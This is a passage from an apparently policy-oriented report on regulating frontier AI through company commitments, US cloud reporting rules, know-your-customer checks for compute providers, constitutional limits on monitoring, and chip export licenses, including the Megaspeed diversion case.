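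Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting embedded evaluators from organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators have started work.

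That second essay, from November, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
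- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders employee-like access.
- **A speed limit.** A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** A developer may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block internal training goes well beyond the June framework. Unlike the testing of releases, it requires someone who can see that a run has started and stop it. Anthropic does much of its computing on other companies' machines, such as Amazon's at New Carlisle. Amodei's principles apply to the developer, so they would not require the owner of the machines to detect or stop a forbidden run, but a facility license could.

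Embedded evaluators also differ from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who work where the reactor is. An evaluator at Anthropic can read training plans and logs, talk to staff and learn why the company is running an experiment. That is a better way to detect a breach of the speed limit than inspecting the data center, because the company could use the same chips lawfully for safety research on the new model or unlawfully for capability research that uses the model. But the evaluator has no right to count the chips in Amazon's building and can't see what Amazon's other customers do. A licensing regime would probably need both embedded evaluators and resident inspectors at data centers, along with compute accounting to connect their findings.

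### Approval without a license

While the companies were publishing plans, the US government began to control access to new models without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

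The government went further after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Within days, it limited the use of both models, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic declined to comment beyond a blog post. Officials then intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios calls the two episodes "improvised regulation" that fears about cyberattacks forced on the administration.

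Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the companies also needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their cybersecurity models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The rules remained secret at least until September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework.

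These events are better evidence of what companies will tolerate than any of their blueprints, because the restrictions applied to products they wanted to sell. They are weak evidence of consent, because a developer that depends on the government for contracts, export permission and goodwill may comply with a request it thinks unlawful. The arrangement lacks most of what would make a license fair, such as published conditions and a right of appeal, so a company used to it might see a formal license as an improvement. Anthropic does ask for consistent treatment of developers and expedited court review.

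### Trump and the slowdown

Parekh reports that rivals Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed with the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Altman had already told Congress in July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Parekh writes that Washington called the idea a hoax. On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and presented a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House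 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Six AI companies signed a "super intelligence" safety accord, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The article lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not on that list, though they own three of the five largest AI data centers and would be among the most important holders of any facility license.

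Trump's position doesn't rule out licenses, since his administration was already deciding who could use certain models. But it makes a US limit on chip concentration very unlikely while he is in office, because such a limit is meant to hold back development.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would damage startups. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), by contrast, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the competing companies write the rules. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, the company was ahead of OpenAI, profitable, and preparing to go public. Karpf thinks Amodei should have less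 power over the outcome even if his concern is genuine.

The full case against the companies is stronger than either man's version alone. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a new competitor. The companies know the most about the technology, so they influence where thresholds are set, and in 2023 Smith openly offered Microsoft's expertise for setting them. Much of what the companies propose is what they already do. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would burden its rivals more. Under Hassabis's plan, the regulated companies would pay the regulator. If all the companies slow down together, the leader keeps its lead. The case doesn't depend on executives being insincere, because they may honestly come to believe in rules that suit them.

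Anthropic replied to Sacks that the California law it supported exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that it has no reason to harm startups, which are important customers. Its June framework has a similar exemption. Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with regulation. A company seeking protection would be expected to avoid both positions. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), although he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

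This answers Sacks fairly well but doesn't answer Karpf, whose complaint is about who decides. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests a partial remedy in response to a similar offer that AI companies made to the G7 governments. It recommends accepting the companies' help, but involving government and civil society in writing the standards and making the results enforceable.

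The charge applies more strongly to facility licenses than to rules for models. A small developer can stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a small cloud company that wants to rent out 100 H100s is far above MIRI's limit. It would have to pay for security and monitoring or give up its own building. Smith partly anticipated this objection: he would let developers and infrastructure operators qualify with their own data centers, and he expected licensing to leave developers with several suppliers. Whether it would depends on how much the security standards cost to meet, and Microsoft would have been well placed to advise on those standards.

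### What companies have accepted

Public statements are weak evidence of how a company would behave under a license. Within about three years, OpenAI supported a licensing agency, opposed requiring approval before release, and then asked for mandatory rules. A company also loses nothing by supporting a bill it expects to fail. Companies seldom have to act on a promise to slow down if rivals do the same, because the rivals may never agree.

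Anthropic has shown signs of both speeding up and slowing down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Later that month, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The delay puts it at a real competitive disadvantage, since Amodei believes American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He calls such steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

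Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add twelve weeks in total, while the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

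AI companies accept physical inspection of data centers less often than any other form of oversight, although it is the measure a limit on chip concentration needs most. Of these proposals, OpenAI's 2023 call for an authority that could "inspect systems" comes closest to physical inspection. Companies have stronger reasons to accept conditions on their data centers when they get chips in return, as they do under some US export licenses.

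| Measure | Who has publicly accepted it | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests or audits | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind; the six signers of the White House accord | OpenAI and Anthropic had outsiders test models by 2023; the accord's audits are voluntary |
| Resident evaluators | Anthropic; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft welcomed the plan that includes them | Anthropic |
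| Reporting | Microsoft for large training runs; Anthropic and OpenAI for safety incidents | Large developers must report serious incidents under California law |
| Power to block | Anthropic for releases and, since November 2026, training; Hassabis for US releases once tests are reliable; OpenAI for access to dangerous systems | No federal law; the US government has restricted access informally since June 2026 |
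| Physical inspection of data centers | No company explicitly; OpenAI in 2023 accepted inspection of "systems" | No company under an AI safety law; some export approvals allow site visits |

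## The record of US reporting rules for cloud customers

Reporting is the mildest duty a data center license could impose, because the operator only has to tell the government who uses its machines and how much. In 2023, Microsoft suggested such reports for large training runs. Between 2021 and 2025, the US government tried to make reporting compulsory through two executive orders and two proposed rules, but these efforts produced only one survey of AI developers.

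### Identifying foreign customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for break-ins and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain any records. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computers on which customers run software they choose. Rented accelerators fall under this definition.

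*Executive Order 13984* (2021) lists the records that providers would have to keep: the customer's name, address and national identification number, the source of payment, contact details, and the IP address and time of each login. There is no minimum size, so the rules would cover a foreign student with a free trial account as well as a company renting 10,000 accelerators. Providers would hold these records and would not routinely send them to the government. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt providers with good security practices, and could restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners or for customers in particular countries.

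The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Violating rules issued under that act can bring civil and criminal penalties. But the order placed no requirements on providers until Commerce wrote the rules, and Commerce missed the deadline. It asked for comments in September 2021 and published a proposal in January 2024, three years after the order.

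### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added duties aimed at AI (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the finished models, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This requirement resembles a very basic version of the chip register in MIRI's draft treaty. The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose these duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense.

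Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if it was in a single data center, had network links above 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify the bit width of these operations, so the cluster threshold equals about 101,000 H100s for 16-bit operations or about 50,500 for 8-bit operations. Either is more than 3,000 times MIRI's limit of 16. A cluster at the threshold, running at half its peak speed, would take 23 days to perform 10^26 operations.

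The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would send the same information to their American supplier, who would pass it on to Commerce. Under the interim threshold, a report would be required only if the training run exceeded 10^26 operations and the cluster exceeded 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer with 40,000 H100s would have stayed below the cluster threshold, and so could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in about two months without triggering a report.

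### The January 2024 proposal

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, combined the cloud provisions of both orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Every American provider and reseller would need a written program for identifying customers. They would collect basic details from all customers to determine which were foreign, then verify the identities of the foreign ones. If a customer was a company, they would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it.

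The rules defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. But they exempted foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a customer who wanted to avoid the checks might have rented from one of those.

Under the proposal, a provider would have to report to Commerce any foreign customer's training run that it knew met its definition. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting through deliberate ignorance. The report would give the customer's name, address, payment source, contact details and internet addresses. The proposal covered models that had both certain technical features and capabilities that could aid cyberattacks. It set no fixed number of operations and left the Secretary to publish the technical conditions later, so a provider reading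 it in 2024 could not have calculated which customers it would have to report.

According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a provider would also have to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had failed to fix its problems.

### The September 2024 proposal

The other proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) concerned developers and cluster owners. Any American person or company that planned, within the next six months, to carry out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster would notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

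BIS kept the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking requirement to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the words that had limited a cluster to a single data center, so a cluster spread over several buildings could count. It still didn't specify the number format for counting operations. This mattered by August 2024, because the largest site in the world then had about 80,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate and would have been above the threshold in 8-bit operations but below it in 16-bit operations.

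BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The proposal had no penalty of its own, but the Defense Production Act makes willful refusal to provide required information a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company that can afford 50,000 accelerators, though the prison term might matter to its executives.

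The questions were of limited use for enforcing a concentration limit. BIS had to ask about training, model weights and safety tests, but not about the location and computing power of clusters, which Biden's order had specifically required companies to report. BIS could have added those topics. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to inspect a company's "premises or property" to obtain information, but the proposal relied entirely on written answers. Its stated purpose was to ensure that the defense industry could obtain safe and reliable AI, and BIS said the answers might show a need to stimulate development.

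| Measure | Who reports or records what | Threshold | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 | Cloud providers record the identity of foreign customers | None | The provider keeps it | IEEPA penalties once rules are final; restrictions on accounts |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers report on models, owners on clusters, cloud providers on foreign training runs | 10^26 operations per run; 10^20 per second for clusters | Commerce | Those of the Defense Production Act and IEEPA |
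| January 2024 proposal | Cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | None for identification; the Secretary sets one for training | Commerce, for training runs | IEEPA penalties |
| September 2024 proposal | Developers and cluster owners report every quarter | 10^26 operations per run; 10^20 per second for clusters | BIS | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act |

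### What the government collected and what remains

BIS did collect some information through a compulsory survey. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The September proposal indicates that at least some companies answered, but the answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies replied, how complete the answers were, or whether officials used them. BIS didn't mention a similar survey for companies that owned large clusters without developing models.

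The quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the September proposal as unfinished in November 2024. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending its instructions to collect reports from developers and cluster owners and to make cloud providers report foreign training runs.

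Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, remains in effect. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register extends the underlying cyber emergency for another year and lists the order among the measures taken under it, while marking Biden's order as revoked. The instruction to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers therefore stands, but the 2021 order binds providers only through a final rule, and the January 2024 proposal was still a draft in the fall of 2025. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that his cloud provisions relied on the same emergency, so a president could bring them back without new legislation.

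More recent federal measures take other approaches. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to work with companies on protecting computer systems from AI-enabled attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A November 2026 rule on remote access to chips falls under export control law.

### What a provider would check under Egan and Heim's scheme

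Much of the debate about these rules drew on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023), which proposed bank-style identity checks only for customers using very large amounts of computing. The threshold would start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and officials would revise it regularly. Unlike the cloud rules that Commerce proposed, the scheme would also cover American customers.

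A customer above the threshold would have to prove that it was a real company and name its directors, board members and owners. The provider would check these details against government registries and ask what the computing was for. It would report the customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include being on a US sanctions or export control list, close ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing than the best current models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim consider this an advantage of cloud services over chip exports, because no one can recall a chip after shipping it.

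The provider would measure use in chip-hours, which it already records for billing. Each H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour at half its 16-bit peak, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would equal 56 million H100-hours. A customer renting 20,000 H100s would reach it in 117 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, with access ending at 100% if the customer still hasn't passed the checks. The provider would have 23 days after the 80% warning to complete the checks on this customer.

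That margin shrinks as clusters grow. If one customer could use all of the largest site listed in November 2026, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 38 hours, and the provider would have less than eight hours after the last warning. Egan and Heim partly anticipate this, because they expect customers this large to negotiate contracts in advance, so a provider could do the checks before it switched anything on. This seems right, and it suggests that a license should require checks when a customer signs a contract, with the meter as a backup.

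The scheme's main weakness is that providers would not look at customers' code, data or models. Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users (inference), and a developer's total use may be two to four times what its final training run takes. A count of chip-hours would therefore flag some developers whose models are well below the threshold. Egan and Heim hope the way a customer wants its chips connected will help separate training from inference, but they call for more research on this and do not address rules for inference.

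Customers could also split a project among several providers, as people split bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. To catch this, providers would have to compare customer lists, which might violate antitrust law unless the government clearly permitted it. Providers might also ignore reporting rules if regulators don't enforce them. American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

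### Objections from the cloud industry

Commerce received 21 comments on its 2021 notice. Many commenters supported identity checks, but most worried about the cost. Providers collected no standard set of customer data, and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method. Some commenters thought foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Others doubted that the rules would work, because competent attackers can get past identity checks by using stolen documents, hiding behind shell companies or buying an account that someone else has already verified.

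i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, opposed the January 2024 proposal, expressing "grave concerns." It argued that the rule would harm a wide range of companies, internet users around the world who value their privacy, and ultimately US national security.

The objections about cost and privacy are strong against a rule that covers every foreign customer, including those on free trials, but much weaker against one that covers only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars. Such a customer already deals with the provider's sales staff, and its bank has probably asked for the same ownership documents. The objection about evasion is also weaker for large customers, since a stolen identity may be enough to rent one server but is unlikely to go undetected in negotiations over 20,000 accelerators. Shell companies remain a serious problem with customers of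 any size. The worry about foreign competitors, which Egan and Heim share, depends on how many other countries adopt similar rules.

### When monitoring becomes a search

The US Constitution limits how much a licensed operator could find out about its customers on the government's behalf. Lu (2025) analyzes these limits in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies, so a cloud provider may look through a customer's files for its own reasons and give the government what it finds. If it searches mainly to help the government, it counts as a government agent, and the search has to meet the same constitutional standards as a police search.

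The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company that conducts a search is acting as a government agent. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and whether the company meant to assist it, while others ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search. The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they discover them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for these images, because no law required it to scan them.

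Lu concludes that the January 2024 proposal did not cross this line, because it required providers to report only the training runs they knew about. A rule that made them examine training data probably would. The large providers don't appear to inspect their customers' models today, and they sell "confidential computing" services designed to make such inspection impossible. If they began inspecting under such a rule, they would have trouble convincing a court that they were doing it for their own business reasons.

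Automatic monitoring raises a further difficulty if a provider's software flags a suspicious training run and officials open the data before any employee has examined it. In cases about abuse images, two appeals courts have held that officials go beyond the provider's private search when they open files that only software has flagged, while two others have allowed it. A provider could reduce the risk by having staff review each flagged run, but it would then need an independent business reason for the review.

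A customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, and distinguished them from the contents of the call. Lu puts the amount of computing a customer buys, its usage logs and its payment details in the same category as dialed numbers. Encrypted training data would be more like the contents of a call.

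The protection for encrypted data is the less certain half of this argument. Courts have not settled whether it applies in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital records, notably in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), on cell phone location data. Providers might also use their terms of service to get customers' consent to monitoring. Courts disagree about whether that is enough, and the three largest providers don't currently announce such monitoring in their terms.

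Lu also considers the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people to speak. The government can usually require a company to disclose plain facts, such as that a customer used a certain number of chips for a month. Requiring a provider to judge whether a model could assist cyberattacks is legally riskier because the answer is partly opinion. Lu thinks it would probably be unconstitutional to order a provider to build a way around its own encryption, but some scholars think such code is purely functional and so not protected speech.

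A provider could enforce a customer cap within these limits, because it would need to know only the customer's identity and chip use. A license that allowed inference but forbade training would be harder to enforce, because the provider would have to learn something about the customer's work. Lu suggests that chips could measure and report limited facts about their use without revealing the customer's data.

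### Why reporting got no further

BIS mailed the survey 88 days after it was ordered, while the identity rules ordered in January 2021 were still a draft more than four years later. BIS could send the survey under an existing approval for industrial studies, and only a small number of large companies had to be surveyed. The identity rules would have affected the whole cloud industry and its foreign customers. A license for sites above a high threshold would, like the survey, involve a small number of large companies. Under a limit of 16 H100s, a licensing body would also have to deal with universities, hospitals and small cloud companies.

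Few companies ever had to report, so the record doesn't show that they would refuse. The reporting duties of developers and cluster owners ended because they depended on an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress. Investors in licensed data centers would want longer-lasting rules, as would foreign governments asked to accept similar limits, so a licensing regime would need an act of Congress.

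Congress would also have to extend the duties to American customers. The cloud provisions of both executive orders covered only foreign customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Even if Commerce had finalized the January 2024 rule, no cloud provider would have had to report either company's training runs.

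## Export licenses as a trial of chip caps with approved data centers

Export controls let a government decide who gets accelerators, whereas reporting rules only let it know who has them. A foreign company that needs a license and doesn't have one can't lawfully receive advanced American chips. Since January 2025, the US government has drafted or issued several rules that limit chips or computing power abroad and let approved operators exceed the limit. These rules are the closest thing to a working version of the licensed exception, but they restrict what countries, companies and foreign customers may have rather than how many chips may be in one building.

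### Caps for countries, approvals for operators

BIS published the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Until then, exporters had needed licenses for advanced chips mainly when they shipped to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the new rule extended the license requirement worldwide and then relaxed it for some destinations. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compares the result to the rationing system of the Allied Powers in the First World War. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access, and the arms-embargoed countries got none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, were in a middle group,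 and each had a chip cap for 2025 to 2027.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, so that they didn't depend on the model of chip. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million units:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 per H100 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could double its country's cap by agreeing with Washington on export controls and technology security. Small orders didn't count toward the cap, but according to JD Supra, exporters had to notify BIS before some shipments of 3.2 million or more units of computing performance, or only about 200 H100s.

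The exception for larger operators used the existing validated end user (VEU) program. A VEU is a company or site that the US government has approved in advance, so suppliers don't need a separate license for each shipment. The program mostly served chip factories and other manufacturers until 2024, when BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened it to data centers. The diffusion rule then divided data center approvals into two kinds. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in most of the world. Companies based in the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time.

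| Who receives the chips in a middle-group country | Ceiling in H100s |
|---|---|
| One buyer, through small orders | About 1,700 a year |
| The whole country, 2025–2027 | About 50,000 |
| The whole country, after an agreement with the US | About 100,000 |
| A nationally approved operator, by the end of 2025 | About 100,000 |
| The same operator, by the end of 2026 | About 270,000 |
| The same operator, by the end of 2027 | About 320,000 |
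| A universally approved operator | 7% of its worldwide capacity |

Each nationally approved operator had a ceiling on its cumulative chip purchases that rose each year, and chips bought under that ceiling didn't count toward the country's cap. A single approved company could therefore end up with more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country combined.

Universally approved operators had no fixed ceiling, but they had to keep at least 75% of their capacity in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their capacity at home. Google, with roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put up to 350,000 in a middle-group country such as Brazil and up to 1.25 million in the middle group as a whole, but at least 2.5 million would have had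 to stay in the United States.

In return, operators of both kinds accepted duties much like those in the draft treaties. They had to meet the cybersecurity standards that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, secure their buildings and vet their staff. They also had to tell BIS who their customers were, report regularly on their chips and let American officials visit. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three paragraphs of one supplement.

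The diffusion rule did not directly limit how many chips could be in one place. An approved operator could have put all 320,000 of its chips on one campus, and would have had a reason to, since each site cost money to secure. An unapproved country could also have put its 50,000 in one place. The rule would have tested whether a government can ration chips and make exceptions for operators it trusts, but not whether it can keep clusters small.

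### Why the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Days before that date, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

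The chip industry's American trade association, SIA (2025), had objected strongly in comments filed in April. It disputed the government's statement that the rule would affect only the most dangerous AI work, and described a worldwide licensing system with national quotas that covered ordinary products, including consumer ones and older chips, "regardless of use case or cluster size." Chip makers lose sales under any quota, but this complaint has force. A hospital group in Poland that wanted 2,000 chips for medical images would have competed with a company training a language model for the same national allowance. The complaint applies less to a concentration limit, which is based on cluster size, though a limit of 16 H100s would still cover the hospital group.

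The promised replacement took a year and a half. Meanwhile, the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and lawyers couldn't tell which parts were still valid guidance. No operator had to comply with its data center conditions, so it is unknown whether the caps would have held or how many companies would have sought approval.

### Approvals for two Gulf companies

The administration negotiated individual deals while it had no general rule. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allotment comes to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, close to what the diffusion rule would have allowed a nationally approved operator by the end of 2025.

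The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements and assigned BIS to monitor compliance. G42 had also agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and Humain had promised not to buy from Huawei. The US government obtained these expensive commitments even though its only power over the two foreign companies was its control of the chip supply.

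The Gulf approvals are the best available evidence that operators will accept conditions on a data center, but the evidence has weaknesses. US law keeps the contents of export licenses confidential, so outsiders can't check the government's claim that the requirements are strict. Both buyers are close to their governments, which wanted good relations with Washington for reasons unrelated to AI, so a private company with shareholders might have bargained harder. The approvals also cover only a fraction of the chips the two countries hope to buy. This limit may be their most useful feature for a regulator, since a company that expects to ask for more chips later has a reason to keep its promises. Aguirre's plan for remote permission in installments relies on the same incentive.

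### A draft with duties that grow

In early 2026, press reports described a draft rule that would again cover most of the world, with requirements that increased with the number of chips. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a simple review. Buyers placing larger orders would need clearance before anyone applied for a license, and might have to disclose their business plans and allow site visits by American officials. Above 200,000 chips for one company in one country, the host government would have to give security assurances and invest in American AI.

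The two thresholds are about 2,500 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The draft resembled a licensing system for large facilities more than the diffusion rule did, because it spared small buyers and gave no country a fixed quota. It also mixed security with trade policy. A promise to invest in Texas does not show what a data center in Riyadh is computing, and a regulator that can weigh investment against security may approve a badly secured site because the investment is large.

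The administration never issued the draft. By August it was preparing a smaller rule, which Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* calls a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

### Megaspeed

The smaller rule came out in November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing advanced Nvidia chips on to China.

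Shipping the chips to China without a license was illegal, but a Chinese company could generally rent them and train on them while they stayed in Malaysia. Renting was allowed because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls didn't cover computing power provided through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

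The investigation of Megaspeed was slow. According to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents and the Singapore authorities inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. In November 2026, the two departments were still promising to prosecute any crimes that "may have occurred".

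By then the affair had become political. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but returned by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a rupture with China. If so, the delay had nothing to do with the quality of the evidence. A regulator under an international chip agreement would face the same temptation to hold back whenever it caught a company from an important country breaking the rules.

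Huang has acknowledged that buyers diverted some chips to China (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, based on its own tracking of chip production (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At 700 watts each, that would be about 2.1 million H100s, or perhaps half as many if the figure includes servers and cooling. Either number is at or above the top of the range that Scher and colleagues thought likely in 2025. This is one firm's estimate, and the firm sells the underlying data, but if it is even roughly correct, the existing licenses did not keep chips where the government had approved them.

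### When a data center needs a license

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the public has 60 days to comment. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but the chips are the same.

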